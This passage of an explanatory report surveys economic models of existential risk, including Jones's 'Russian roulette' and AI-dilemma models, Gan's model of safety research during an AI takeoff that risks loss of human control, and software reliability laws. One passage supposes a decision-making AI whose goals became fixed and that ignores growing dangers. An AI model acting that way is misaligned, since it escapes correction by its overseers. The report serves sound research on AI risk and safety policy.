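Long-run survival requires the floor risk to add up to a finite total over time, so φ in Jones's notation would have to rise towards 1. If the floor starts at 0.05% a year and falls by 1% a year, it adds 0.05 to the cumulative hazard and reduces the chance of lasting forever by about 5%.

To lower the floor, society would have to find new kinds of protection, as engineers do against common-cause failures. Jones treats φ as fixed, which is reasonable over one decade but much less so over thousands of years.

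Sandberg and Armstrong describe how this could work for their backup copies. An error in the system that detects and replaces lost copies could destroy every copy, however many there are. The owner can run several of these systems independently, with a higher-level system to repair them. If the number of systems also grows logarithmically with time, the risk from such errors can keep falling. But this doesn't protect against outside events that destroy everything at once. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such events to become the main risk eventually, and the final one may be matter becoming too unstable to store information.

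### Natural extinction as a floor

Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers already put a floor under the total risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used humanity's survival so far to estimate an upper limit on this natural risk. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and a constant yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 would have given it only a 10% chance of lasting that long. The same calculation for the 2 million years of the genus *Homo* gives 1 in 870,000, the limit that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite.

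These figures are upper limits, so the true risk may be much lower. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also give a limit of 1 in 14,000 that they consider almost certain, because at a higher rate *Homo sapiens* would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long.

The record could be misleading because only a species that survives long enough to study its own past can make this calculation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias and found that it would usually raise the limits by less than a factor of two. The bias could be severe if intelligent observers almost never appear early in a species' history, which they consider implausible. Their limits are also consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals and with the frequency of large disasters, such as impacts by asteroids at least 5 km wide, which happen about once every 6 million years.

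A natural hazard of 1 in 870,000 a year halves the chance of survival every 600,000 years. Jones's floor, if it recurred, would be more than 400 times as high. The natural hazard lowers the chance of survival by only about 1% over 10,000 years, but by two-thirds over a million years. The civilization in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation has a 65% chance of never destroying itself, but about a 21% chance of also surviving natural hazards at this rate for a million years.

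Economists leave this floor out of their models because it hardly affects the choices they study. If natural hazards are independent of policy, they reduce the chance of survival by the same proportion under every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. They also have little effect on how much a planner values the future. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) show that a constant background hazard has the same effect as a higher discount rate. A hazard of 1 in 870,000 a year would raise a discount rate of 3% to 3.0001%. Jones also suggests handling other existential risks through the discount factor.

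Both shortcuts require the natural hazard to stay the same whatever people do, but technology could change it in either direction. Better asteroid defences would lower the floor, while modern travel could help a natural disease spread much further. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave out the possibility that technology reduces natural risk, and say that including it would only strengthen their case for growth.

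### Hazards that rise with consumption

Jones's floor stays constant, but an unmitigated hazard can rise as the economy grows. Growiec and Prettner consider a future in which AI systems more capable than humans make society's main decisions. Growth might have dangerous side effects, such as pollution or new weapons, and the AI might do nothing to reduce the danger if its goals became fixed before anyone recognized it.

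The April 2026 revision of their paper uses two hazard functions, both milder than Aschenbrenner's power of consumption. Consumption C is measured relative to the subsistence level. In the first function, the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption:

δ = ε × ln C

If C starts at 1 and grows at a constant rate g, the hazard is εgt, so it rises by the same amount every year. The chance of surviving to year t is e^(−εgt²/2), which goes to zero, and the expected time until extinction is

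√(π/(2εg))

With ε at 0.0001, this is about 890 years if consumption grows at 2% a year and 230 years if it grows at 30%. Faster growth makes extinction come sooner here because safety measures don't change in response to the danger.

In the second function, the hazard rises towards an upper limit, δ_max:

δ = δ_max × (1 − e^(−ζ(C − 1)))

Growiec and Prettner set ζ at 0.00005, so the hazard reaches half its limit, δ_max, when consumption is about 14,000 times the subsistence level. At 30% growth, an economy starting from subsistence would reach that level in 32 years. The hazard then levels off near δ_max and has the same effect as a floor. Extinction is certain for any positive limit, and once the hazard is near that limit, it takes about 1/δ_max years on average.

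A planner may still accept such a hazard in return for faster growth, even though extinction is eventually certain, because it discounts the distant future heavily. Growiec and Prettner compare AI that raises growth to 30% a year with a safe world that grows at 1.75%. With a discount rate of 3% and γ at 1.5, the planner accepts a δ_max of up to 0.0088% a year, which means an average wait of about 11,000 years for extinction. With logarithmic utility, it accepts up to 1.65% a year, an average wait of only 60 years. If the hazard instead rises without limit, the planner with γ at 1.5 rejects the AI unless ε is almost exactly zero.

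In both cases, extinction is certain because nothing reduces the hazard, but modest safety efforts could change that. Suppose safety spending H multiplied the first hazard by e^(−bH) while consumption grew exponentially. Without this spending, the hazard would grow only in proportion to time, so logarithmic growth in spending, H = c × ln t, would be enough for survival if bc were greater than 2. For the second hazard, bc would only have to exceed 1. If the hazard instead fell as a power of safety spending, spending that grew at any constant percentage rate would be enough in either case. Growiec and Prettner expect that an AI whose goals remained open to correction would take the risk into account, so the hazard would rise and then fall, as in Aschenbrenner's model.

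## Jones's Russian roulette model of risk per new technology

Most of the models so far concern state risk, which a civilization faces for as long as it has dangerous technology. Developing something new carries a different risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. Their examples are a frontier virology lab and an AI with unknown but immediate effects. Transition risk accrues with each technological advance instead of each year.

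### Surviving an endless series of discoveries

Let p_n be the chance that the nth new technology causes a catastrophe, given that civilization has survived the earlier ones. The chance of surviving all of them is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

As with yearly risks, this product is positive exactly when the p_n have a finite sum and no single technology is certain to be fatal. A constant risk of 1% per technology leaves a 37% chance of surviving the first 100 technologies and a 0.004% chance of surviving the first 1,000.

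Falling risks may not be enough for long-run survival either. If successive technologies carry risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving N of them is 1/(N + 1), which goes to zero as N grows. If the risks are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance stays above one half. Among risks that follow a power of n, only those that fall faster than 1/n leave a positive chance of long-run survival.

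This condition does not depend on calendar time. A civilization that makes one discovery a century has the same chance of surviving its first thousand discoveries as one that makes a discovery every day. If a civilization ever stops making discoveries, its total is finite.

### Why richer people stop taking the gamble

Charles Jones used this kind of risk in the "Russian roulette" model of *Life and Growth* (2016). In the version that appears in Jones's 2013 draft of *Life and Growth*, each period has one person, who starts with consumption c and decides whether to do research. Research kills that person with probability π and otherwise raises consumption by a proportion ḡ. Death has a utility of zero, so research is worthwhile if

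(1 − π) × u(c(1 + ḡ)) > u(c)

For small gains, this is roughly

ḡ > ũ × π/(1 − π)

where ũ is again the value of a year of life, measured in years of current consumption. If ũ is 6 and research raises consumption by 2%, a person should accept a risk of up to about 0.33%. Once people are rich enough for ũ to reach 60, the limit drops to about 0.033%.

Research can continue forever if γ is below 1, because ũ levels off, as in Aschenbrenner's model. If γ is above 1, even a tiny risk eventually outweighs the gain and research stops. Research also stops under logarithmic utility, because ũ then rises without limit with the logarithm of consumption.

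In the 2013 draft, a disaster kills one generation and another is born afterwards. Jones's 2010 draft of *Life and Growth* uses a slightly different model and also considers a disaster that ends the whole economy. Each generation chooses its own growth rate, and faster growth is more dangerous. Catastrophe is certain if γ is below 1. If γ is 1 or more, growth falls to zero as consumption approaches a limit, and an economy that has avoided disaster up to then goes on forever. Logarithmic utility (γ = 1) therefore makes long-run survival possible in this model, whereas it made catastrophe certain under Trammell and Aschenbrenner's power law for state risk.

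Jones acknowledges that the roulette model leaves out research that saves lives. He includes it in a richer model, which Aschenbrenner later extended to existential risk. With this research included, concern for safety can slow consumption growth, for example from 4% a year to 1%, but never stops it.

### The best level of technology to stop at

Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the roulette model in continuous time as

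δ = δ̄ × (dA/dt)/A

where A is the level of technology. The hazard rate is proportional to technology's growth rate, so each one percent advance carries the same risk at any speed. Adding up the hazard from the starting level A0 to the final level Â gives

X = δ̄ × ln(Â/A0)

and a long-run survival probability of (A0/Â)^δ̄. With δ̄ at 0.01, a thousandfold advance leaves a 93% chance of survival. But X is finite only if technology stops advancing or approaches a limit. Slower growth doesn't help if technology still increases without limit.

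Suppose people consume everything that technology allows. A society that stops at Â enjoys utility u(Â) forever, which is worth u(Â)/ρ at a discount rate of ρ. A small further advance adds u′(Â)/ρ per unit of technology, but brings a risk of δ̄/Â per unit of losing u(Â)/ρ. The best stopping level makes the two equal:

u′(Â) = (δ̄/Â) × u(Â)

The discount rate cancels out because both the gain and the possible loss last forever. With the same utility function as before, the solution for γ above 1 is

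Â = ((δ̄ + γ − 1)/δ̄)^(1/(γ−1))

If δ̄ is 0.01 and γ is 2, Â is 1.01/0.01, or 101. If A starts at A0 = 1, where living is no better than being dead, X is 0.01 × ln 101, or 0.046, and the chance of survival is 95%. The table applies the same condition to other values.

| Curvature of utility | Stopping level, δ̄ = 0.01 | Survival | Stopping level, δ̄ = 0.1 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | Never stops | 0 | Never stops | 0 |
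| γ = 1 | about 10^43 | 37% | 22,000 | 37% |
| γ = 1.5 | 2,601 | 92% | 36 | 70% |
| γ = 2 | 101 | 95% | 11 | 79% |
| γ = 3 | 14 | 97% | 4.6 | 86% |

Under logarithmic utility, the chance of survival is 37% for any value of δ̄. The stopping level is e^(1/δ̄), so if each advance is safer, the planner goes further and the cumulative hazard is still 1.

Most of the risk in the main example may still lie ahead. If γ is 2 and a year of life today is worth four times annual consumption, as in the earlier simulations, the technology level is now 5. Society would stop developing technology at about 20 times today's level, after 150 years of 2% growth, with a 97% chance of surviving until then.

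### How long to run a dangerous AI

Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in final form in 2024. In his model, a society runs an advanced AI for T years, during which consumption grows at rate g and extinction has a hazard rate of δ. It then switches the AI off, which ends the growth and the danger. The cumulative hazard is δT, or (δ/g) × ln(c*/c0), where c0 and c* are consumption before and after. This is the roulette law with δ̄ equal to δ/g, and the best time to stop is when ũ reaches g/δ.

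Jones sets g at 10% a year, δ at 1% and today's ũ at 6, so society should run the AI until ũ reaches 10. Under logarithmic utility, this takes 40 years, multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it takes 4.5 years, raises consumption by 57% and carries a 4% risk. If δ is 2%, ũ is already above the limit of 5, and society should never switch the AI on. Jones calls his two values for δ "completely made up", so how much the outcome changes between them matters more than either result.

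He also considers a single gamble on AI in a world that would otherwise grow at 2% a year. With γ at 2, society should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth, and only 7.1% in return for infinite consumption, because utility has an upper limit. But if the AI raises growth to 10% and also halves the ordinary death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the acceptable risk rises to 29%, because longer lives don't have the diminishing returns that consumption does.

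A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, adds 2% growth without AI to Jones's first model and spreads the risk over time. With nearly logarithmic utility, the optimal length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. The post also considers a six-month pause for safety research that lowers the AI's yearly hazard by 5% or 10%. In its examples, the pause is worth the delay only if utility has little curvature and either the discount rate is low or the hazard falls by 10%.

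### Safety spending makes endless growth possible

Stopping is the only route to survival in the roulette model because nothing makes later advances safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add safety measures and allow for both kinds of risk:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × (dA/dt)^ζ × x^β

As before, x is the fraction of potential consumption that people keep, and β is above 1. The new exponent is ζ, and doubling the speed of development multiplies the hazard by 2^ζ. Setting ζ to zero gives the earlier law for state risk. Setting α to −1, ζ to 1 and x to 1 gives the roulette model.

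If technology grows at a constant rate g, dA/dt equals gA, and the law becomes

δ = δ̄ × g^ζ × A^(α+ζ) × x^β

This has the same form as the state-risk law, with α + ζ in place of α. Continued growth is therefore compatible with survival only if β exceeds α + ζ, for the same reason that β had to exceed α under state risk. If the condition holds and γ is above 1, the planner's choices eventually make the hazard fall at the rate

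g(β − α − ζ)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1)

In the roulette case, α + ζ is zero, so the condition always holds. If g is 2%, β is 2 and γ is 1.5, the hazard eventually falls by 0.8% a year while consumption grows by 1.6%.

In a rough calculation with δ̄ at 0.01 and a 2% discount rate, safety spending allows growth to continue forever with almost no extra risk. The planner starts giving up consumption for safety when technology is about 670 times its starting level, and the chance of long-run survival is about 91%. Without safety measures, the best choice was to stop growth at 2,601 times the starting level, with a 92% chance of survival.

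### When faster development changes the total risk

Faster technological development raises the hazard rate but shortens the time civilization spends in any given range of technology levels. Without safety measures, the hazard accumulated over a small range is therefore proportional to (dA/dt)^(ζ−1). Faster development lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, raises it if ζ is above 1, and has no effect on it if ζ is 1, as in both of Jones's models.

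A planner who is already giving up consumption reacts to faster development by giving up more. The accumulated hazard is then proportional to dA/dt raised to the power ζ(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1) − 1, so speed raises total risk only if

ζ > 1 + β/(γ − 1)

With β at 2, this threshold is 5 if γ is 1.5 and 3 if γ is 2. The table shows how the hazard from a small range of technology levels changes when society passes through that range twice as fast, with β at 2 and γ at 1.5.

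| Response of hazard to speed | Without safety measures | With a planner's response |
|---|---|---|
| ζ = 0 (state risk) | Multiplied by 0.5 | Multiplied by 0.5 |
| ζ = 0.5 | Multiplied by 0.71 | Multiplied by 0.54 |
| ζ = 1 (Russian roulette) | Unchanged | Multiplied by 0.57 |
| ζ = 2 | Doubled | Multiplied by 0.66 |

The figures in the last column apply only to a brief acceleration. A longer one also changes the value of the future, which can raise or lower the planner's willingness to protect it. The threshold remains 1 until the planner starts giving up consumption.

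Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that ζ is always below the higher threshold if γ is at most 2, α is at least −1 and β exceeds α + ζ. But they warn that their hazard law understates how much consumption society must give up to make several experiments safe at once. Suppose halving the risk from an experiment requires halving consumption while it runs. Two experiments in sequence then require two periods of halved consumption, but two at the same time require only one, because the same sacrifice halves the risk from both.

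This is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which helps against outbreaks from any number of labs. It doesn't hold for protective equipment that every lab needs separately. If most safety measures are like protective equipment, the planner's response does less to offset the danger of speed, and the true threshold could be much closer to 1.

### Stopping under transition risk and state risk

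A permanent halt to technological development ends pure transition risk, so the cumulative hazard stays finite, whereas under state risk a halt makes it infinite. In the abstract of their December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that a growing literature on this tradeoff treats stagnation as perfectly safe. Stagnation is perfectly safe only if existing technology poses no risk.

Stopping development may not be the best choice even under pure transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that, without safety measures, stopping is optimal only when ζ is exactly 1. Risk per advance is almost zero for a fast enough burst of development if ζ is below 1, and for slow enough development if ζ is above 1. Some further growth is therefore better than stopping in both cases, as long as society can choose its speed.

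When ζ is above 1, slowing technology's growth can also make endless growth survivable. Suppose the hazard is proportional to the square of technology's growth rate (ζ = 2 and α = −2) and is 0.1% a year today. If the growth rate starts at 2% and falls as 1/(1 + t/50), technology still increases without limit, but the hazard follows 0.001/(1 + t/50)². This is the earlier κ = 2 path, on which the chance of surviving forever is 95%. On the same growth path with ζ = 1 and α = −1, the hazard falls only as 1/(1 + t/50), and catastrophe is certain.

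A civilization may face both state risk and transition risk, as in Gan's 2026 model of an AI takeoff. Long-run survival then requires the total of each to be finite. Suppose the society that stops at a technology level of 101 also faces a state risk of 0.01% a year from what it has built. Its chance of survival, 95% for the advance alone, falls to 35% after 10,000 years at that level and eventually to zero. Continuing to advance could remove the state risk, but long-run survival would still require the total transition risk of the further advances to be finite.

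## Gan's 2026 model of safety research during an AI takeoff

Gan's model combines state risk and transition risk. Protection comes entirely from a stock of safety knowledge. Research adds to this stock, which then keeps lowering the hazard in later months.

The model describes an AI laboratory during a takeoff, a period in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. The takeoff starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Time is measured in months, so hazard rates are per month.

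### Hazard and accumulated knowledge

Let F be AI capability, which rises from 0 to 1 during the takeoff, and let Z be safety knowledge. The hazard rate is

δ = (h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt) × e^(−Z)

Here h(F) is the state hazard of operating a model with capability F before any protection, and k(F) × dF/dt is the unprotected hazard of advancing to a stronger one, which is proportional to the speed of progress. Knowledge Z starts at zero and lowers both hazards in the same proportion, with each increase of 0.69 (ln 2) in Z halving them.

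Gan measures knowledge by how far it lowers the logarithm of the hazard, so the exponential form is true by definition. The substantive assumption concerns how fast research adds to Z:

dZ/dt = σ × y(s), with y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05)

The yield, σ, is the knowledge gained from a month of research when the laboratory spends its usual 5% of compute (AI chips and the data centres that run them) on safety. Half of this knowledge comes from studying deployed models, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of s, the share of compute spent on safety research, so each extra percentage point adds less than the one before.

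The table uses Gan's fitted yield of 0.0861 a month and holds capability constant.

| Share of compute spent on safety | Hazard removed per month | Time to halve the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.2% | 16.1 months |
| 5% | 8.3% | 8.0 months |
| 10% | 9.9% | 6.7 months |
| 20% | 12.1% | 5.4 months |
| 55% | 17.0% | 3.7 months |
| 100% | 21.0% | 2.9 months |

Spending 20 times the usual share of compute on safety makes research only 2.7 times as fast. Growth in total compute doesn't help in this version of the model, because learning depends on the share and not on the amount.

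### Where the 8.3% comes from

The scenario's main numbers come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In its example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of AI takeover. Strict limits based on outside risk assessments would reduce the risk to about 40%. The group is highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment, and offers the numbers only "for the sake of example".

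A 75% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40% risk to 0.511. Gan treats the stricter regime as a 12-month pause in development at the start of the takeoff, with the usual 5% of compute going to safety. The full-speed path then follows, but with a year's extra knowledge. The yield has to satisfy

0.018 + 1.386 × e^(−12σ) = 0.511

where 0.018 is the hazard from operating the initial model during the pause. The solution is σ = 0.0861, which means that a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, in which a year of safety research multiplied the hazard by e^(−1.03), uses the same yield and so provides no independent support for it.

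Nobody has measured this yield. The 8.3% is calculated from the AI Futures Project's judgment about risk and Gan's decision to represent the stricter regime as a pause. If the group had guessed that the regime would leave a 60% risk, the same calculation would give a yield of 3.6% a month, and a guess of 20% would give 14.5%.

In later work from the AI Futures Project, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) are less hopeful about a short delay. They estimate that capping compute for capability research could delay the takeoff by a year, which they call "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover". If that means a remaining risk above 50%, and the risk without a delay is still 75%, the yield in Gan's calculation would be below about 5.8% a month.

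Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown". Even at the fitted yield, reducing the takeoff risk to 5% would require a pause of nearly four years at the start if safety research keeps its usual share of compute. If all compute went to safety, 15 months would be enough.

### What a monthly ceiling requires

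Gan asks whether a regulator can promise to cap both the hazard rate and delay. The cap on the hazard rate is 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each, close to the 1% that the AI Futures Project uses as an example. The cap on delay is 12 months for any capability milestone, because the project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted.

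Without safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling and means an average wait of about 11 days until catastrophe. Knowledge must therefore reach ln 57, or 4.05, by the end of the takeoff, enough to halve the hazard 5.8 times. With all compute on safety, research adds at most 0.236 to knowledge each month, so this takes at least 17.2 months. With the usual 5% of compute on safety, it takes 47 months.

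The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the 12 of delay. If the true yield is below 57% of the fitted value, even 30 months of all-out safety research is not enough, so no policy can keep both promises.

One policy that can keep them is to devote all compute to safety for 12 months and then follow the full-speed path a year late. Total compute has quadrupled by then, so the same development work needs an eighth of it instead of half. The laboratory uses the rest for safety and serves no customers until the takeoff is complete. This policy works if the yield is at least 69% of the fitted value. At the fitted yield, it leaves a takeoff risk of 2%.

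The policy also relies on early knowledge continuing to protect much stronger models. If half of this knowledge loses its value as capability rises from 0 to 1, the policy needs a yield 7% above the fitted value.

A less drastic option is to leave the development schedule unchanged and take extra safety compute from customers, mostly early in the takeoff. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that this cuts the risk from 75% to 51%.

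Knowledge gained early is so valuable because most of the danger comes late. At full speed, the unprotected hazard rises about 1,200-fold in 18 months, so its logarithm grows by an average of 0.39 a month. Safety research offsets only 0.086 of that monthly growth, and would offset only 0.236 with all available compute. The actual hazard therefore rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20, and three-quarters of the cumulative hazard accumulates in the last three months.

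Gan compares the benefit and cost of a short pause at each date. If A is the hazard still ahead and w is the monthly hazard of standing still, a pause at the usual safety share lowers cumulative hazard by about

σA − w

per month. At the start this is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. It turns negative at month 15.9, mainly because the hazard of operating the latest model has by then risen to about 0.08 a month. This calculation assumes that the laboratory resumes development at the same pace after the pause, although growing compute could let it catch up.

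### If danger continues after completion

In Gan's main scenario, the danger ends when the takeoff is complete, for example because an AI still under human control could help align its successors. The 25% chance of surviving a full-speed takeoff is then also the chance of long-run survival.

In appendices, Gan lets state hazard continue after completion and decline as safety research goes on. Capability stops rising, so there is no further transition risk. In one version, all of the final model's state hazard continues, but Gan scales every hazard down so that the total risk from the takeoff and its aftermath is still 75%. About five-sixths of the cumulative hazard then comes after completion, and the risk during the takeoff is only about 21%.

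Late delays are much more useful in this version because A no longer falls to zero at completion, so knowledge gained at the end still reduces risk throughout the aftermath. Among policies that use a year of delay, a ceiling on monthly hazard lowers total risk by 52 percentage points, compared with 11 in the main scenario. Restricting laboratories to older models for AI research lowers it by 30 points instead of 7. An early pause that moves research compute into safety lowers it by about 55 points in both scenarios.

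The outcome is far worse if the takeoff alone carries the 75% risk and the aftermath adds to it. At full speed, knowledge reaches 18 × 0.0861, or 1.55, by completion. This leaves a state hazard of 2.82 × e^(−1.55), or about 0.60 a month. If it then falls at the fitted yield, the cumulative hazard after completion is

0.60/0.0861 ≈ 7

The total is finite, so long-run survival is possible, but only about 0.1% (e^(−7)) of the worlds that reach completion survive. The chance of surviving both the takeoff and the long run after it is about 1 in 4,000.

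Only about 1% of the worlds that reach completion are still intact a year later. Those that last three years have a 73% chance of lasting forever, because by then safety research has removed more than 95% of the state hazard.

The table extends this calculation to other policies. Safety research keeps its usual 5% share after completion except in the second row.

| Policy | Takeoff risk | State hazard at completion, per month | Cumulative hazard after completion | Chance of lasting forever |
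|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 0.60 | 6.9 | 0.02% |
| Full speed, then all compute on safety | 75% | 0.60 | 2.5 | 2% |
| 12 months of safety research first, fitted yield | 2% | 0.003 | 0.03 | 95% |
| 12 months of safety research first, 69% of fitted yield | 8% | 0.025 | 0.41 | 61% |

Even if all compute goes into safety after completion, 92% of the worlds that reach completion are still lost. Knowledge gained before completion protects them much better, because it lowers the hazard at the start of the decline. In the third row, knowledge reaches 6.8 by completion, compared with 1.55 at full speed.

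These calculations assume that every world faces the same hazard, but part of the 75% may reflect uncertainty about whether alignment is easy or hard. In an extreme case, alignment is easy in a quarter of worlds and impossible in the rest, where the takeoff always ends in catastrophe. The takeoff risk is still 75%, but every world that reaches completion is safe. The 0.1% therefore depends on how one interprets the original judgment, as well as on the unmeasured yield.

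### If safety knowledge grows more slowly

The total of about 7 holds only if research keeps adding to Z at a constant rate. The rate could rise if stronger AI systems made safety research more productive. In one of Gan's variants, the yield triples by completion. The cumulative hazard afterwards is then 2.3, so about 10% of the worlds that reach completion survive.

Research could also slow down as scientists use up the easier discoveries. If knowledge grows only as c × ln t after completion, the hazard is proportional to

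e^(−c ln t) = t^(−c)

Its total over time is finite only if c is above 1, which is also the condition when safety spending grows logarithmically and risk-generating activity stays constant.

Under this slower growth, each halving of the hazard takes 2^(1/c) times as long as the one before. Long-run survival therefore requires each halving to take less than twice as long as the last.

A slowdown can make survival much less likely even when the cumulative hazard is finite. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.60 a month after completion and initially falls at the fitted yield, but knowledge then follows a logarithmic path, c × ln(1 + 0.0861t/c). The cumulative hazard is about 7 × c/(c − 1). If c is 2, the cumulative hazard is 14, and only about one in a million of the worlds that reach completion survive.

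Aschenbrenner's 2020 model already contains such a path, although its hazard follows a power law. With flat consumption and a constant number of safety scientists, the hazard fell as t^(−1.8) under the simulation's parameters. In Gan's units, this is equivalent to safety knowledge growing as 1.8 × ln t. A power law in safety output and an exponential law in safety knowledge can therefore describe the same hazard, provided that knowledge grows only logarithmically.

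## Failure records and the shape of the decay law

A power law and an exponential law can agree over every period on record and still imply opposite conclusions about long-run survival. There are no past human extinctions to count, so the nearest evidence for choosing between the laws comes from machines and software, which engineers run until they fail, then repair and run again. The failure rate falls as a result, which engineers call "reliability growth".

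### Finitely or infinitely many failures

Let m(t) be the failure rate after t hours of testing and M(t) the expected number of failures up to then. Engineers commonly assume that the failure rate depends on elapsed time but not on when earlier failures happened. The chance of never failing again after time t is then

e^(−(M(∞) − M(t)))

This is the formula for long-run survival, with the expected number of remaining failures as the cumulative hazard. The chance is positive only if M levels off, and engineers classify their models by whether it does. In the Goel-Okumoto model, the failure rate falls exponentially with testing time and the expected total number of failures is finite. In the logarithmic model of Musa and Okumoto, the rate falls like 1/t and M grows like the logarithm of t. In Duane's power law, the rate falls like t^(−s), with slope s below 1, and M grows even faster.

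Duane's law came from hardware, and Crevecoeur's *System evolution and reliability of systems* lists aircraft generators, submarine diesel engines, loading cranes and army trucks among the machines that have followed it. *Power law (Duane) model*, a handbook page from the US standards institute NIST, gives typical slopes of 0.3 to 0.6 in industrial tests, which means that each doubling of testing time cuts the failure rate by 19% to 34%. It describes a test with a slope of 0.3 as minimally effective and one with a slope of 0.6 as close to the state of the art. Duane's formula always implies infinitely many failures, so these slopes are not evidence against a finite total.

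According to Dwyer, Musa advised analysts to choose between an exponential and a logarithmic model by checking which fits the data better. *Are Infinite-Failure NHPP-Based Software Reliability Models Useful?* (2022) still compares the finite and infinite families. But a good fit may not determine what happens in the long run. One of NIST's examples is a 1,500-hour test with eight failures, at 33, 76, 145, 347, 555, 811, 1,212 and 1,499 hours. The table shows what each model predicts with the parameters that make these eight times most probable.

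| Model | Expected failures in the next 1,500 hours | Expected failures in the next 15,000 hours | Chance of never failing again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel–Okumoto (exponential) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 6% |
| Musa–Okumoto (1/t) | 2.5 | 8.9 | 0 |
| Duane (power law, s = 0.36) | 4.5 | 29 | 0 |

The observed times are about 1.5 times as probable under the best-fitting model as under the worst, which is far too small a difference to choose between them.

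Dozens of failures may not be enough to identify the shape of the decay law. Miller (1988), in *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability*, generated failure times from a constant rate, as if the system never improved, and compared them with a logarithmic model. Both models would probably have passed a statistical test, but the numbers of failures they predicted over the next period of the same length differed by a factor of about two.

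### How exponential declines add up to a power law

A program's total failure rate can follow a power law even if the chance that any given fault remains falls exponentially. Suppose a program has 10 faults that each cause a failure about once an hour, 10 that each cause one about once in 10 hours, 10 about once in 100 hours, and so on down to once in 100,000 hours. Programmers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure, so each fault's chance of remaining falls exponentially with time.

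After 10 hours the first group has almost gone, and the program fails 0.47 times an hour, mostly because of the second group. After 100 hours it fails 0.047 times an hour, mostly because of the third. As each group runs out, a rarer one becomes the main cause of failures, so the overall failure rate falls like 1/t. This continues until about 100,000 hours, when the last group starts to run out and the decline becomes exponential.

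Littlewood's model of software failures uses a continuous spread of fault rates. A fault with rate λ adds λe^(−λt) to the expected failure rate at time t, which is its own rate multiplied by the chance that it is still there. Suppose there are N faults whose rates follow a gamma distribution, with a density proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−τλ). A smaller a means that more of the faults are very rare. Averaging over the distribution gives

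m(t) = N × (τ^a/Γ(a)) × ∫ λ^a × e^(−(τ+t)λ) dλ

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The integral equals Γ(a + 1)/(τ + t)^(a+1), and Γ(a + 1) is a × Γ(a), so

m(t) = (Na/τ) × (1 + t/τ)^(−(a+1))

This has the same form as the first hazard paths in the report, 0.001/(1 + t/50)^κ, with κ = a + 1. κ is above 1 for any positive a, and the expected total is N because the program has only N faults to find.

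Miller (1985) shows in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth* that the other models belong to the same family if the number of faults can be infinite.

| Shape a | Long-run failure rate | Model | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite, with a/τ fixed | Falls exponentially | Goel–Okumoto | Finite |
| Above 0 | t^(−(a+1)), faster than 1/t | Littlewood | Finite |
| 0 | 1/t | Musa–Okumoto | Infinite |
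| Between −1 and 0 | t^(−(a+1)), slower than 1/t | Duane | Infinite |

In the first row all faults have the same rate, so no rare ones linger. The last two rows require infinitely many faults, nearly all of them extremely rare. Because the parameter a can pass smoothly through zero, Miller concludes that data from a limited period show no sharp boundary between finite and infinite totals.

There is also little reason to expect the same value of a everywhere. Nagel had programs debugged many times and found that fault rates fell roughly geometrically, like the groups in the example, but the pattern differed between programmers. Miller noted in a 1988 report that a program made of two modules with geometric patterns doesn't generally have a geometric pattern itself.

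### Software failure rates near 1/t

Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, argue that large programs improve about as slowly as they possibly can. Suppose a program starts with N faults and its failure rate falls as programmers remove them. By time t, the expected number of failures is at least t times the current rate, because the rate was higher earlier. It can't exceed N, so

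m(t) ≤ N/t

In the long run, the failure rate of a program with finitely many faults must therefore fall at least as fast as 1/t. Brady and colleagues also argue that the failure rate of large programs follows k/t, for some constant k, over a very wide range of testing times. This claim is less certain because it requires fault rates that vary widely. If all the faults had the same rate, the failure rate would soon fall far below N/t.

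Brady and colleagues rely mainly on Adams's 1984 study of faults in IBM mainframe operating systems. They read it as showing that the density of faults with rate λ is proportional to λ^(−1.5) among the more frequent faults and λ^(−1) among the rarer ones. By the same integral as before, the failure rate would fall first like t^(−0.5) and later like 1/t. This reading depends on their claim that Adams misread his own tables, which they take to show the density multiplied by λ. If the tables showed the density itself, as Adams thought, the failure rate would fall like t^(−1.5) and then t^(−2), and the expected total number of failures would be finite.

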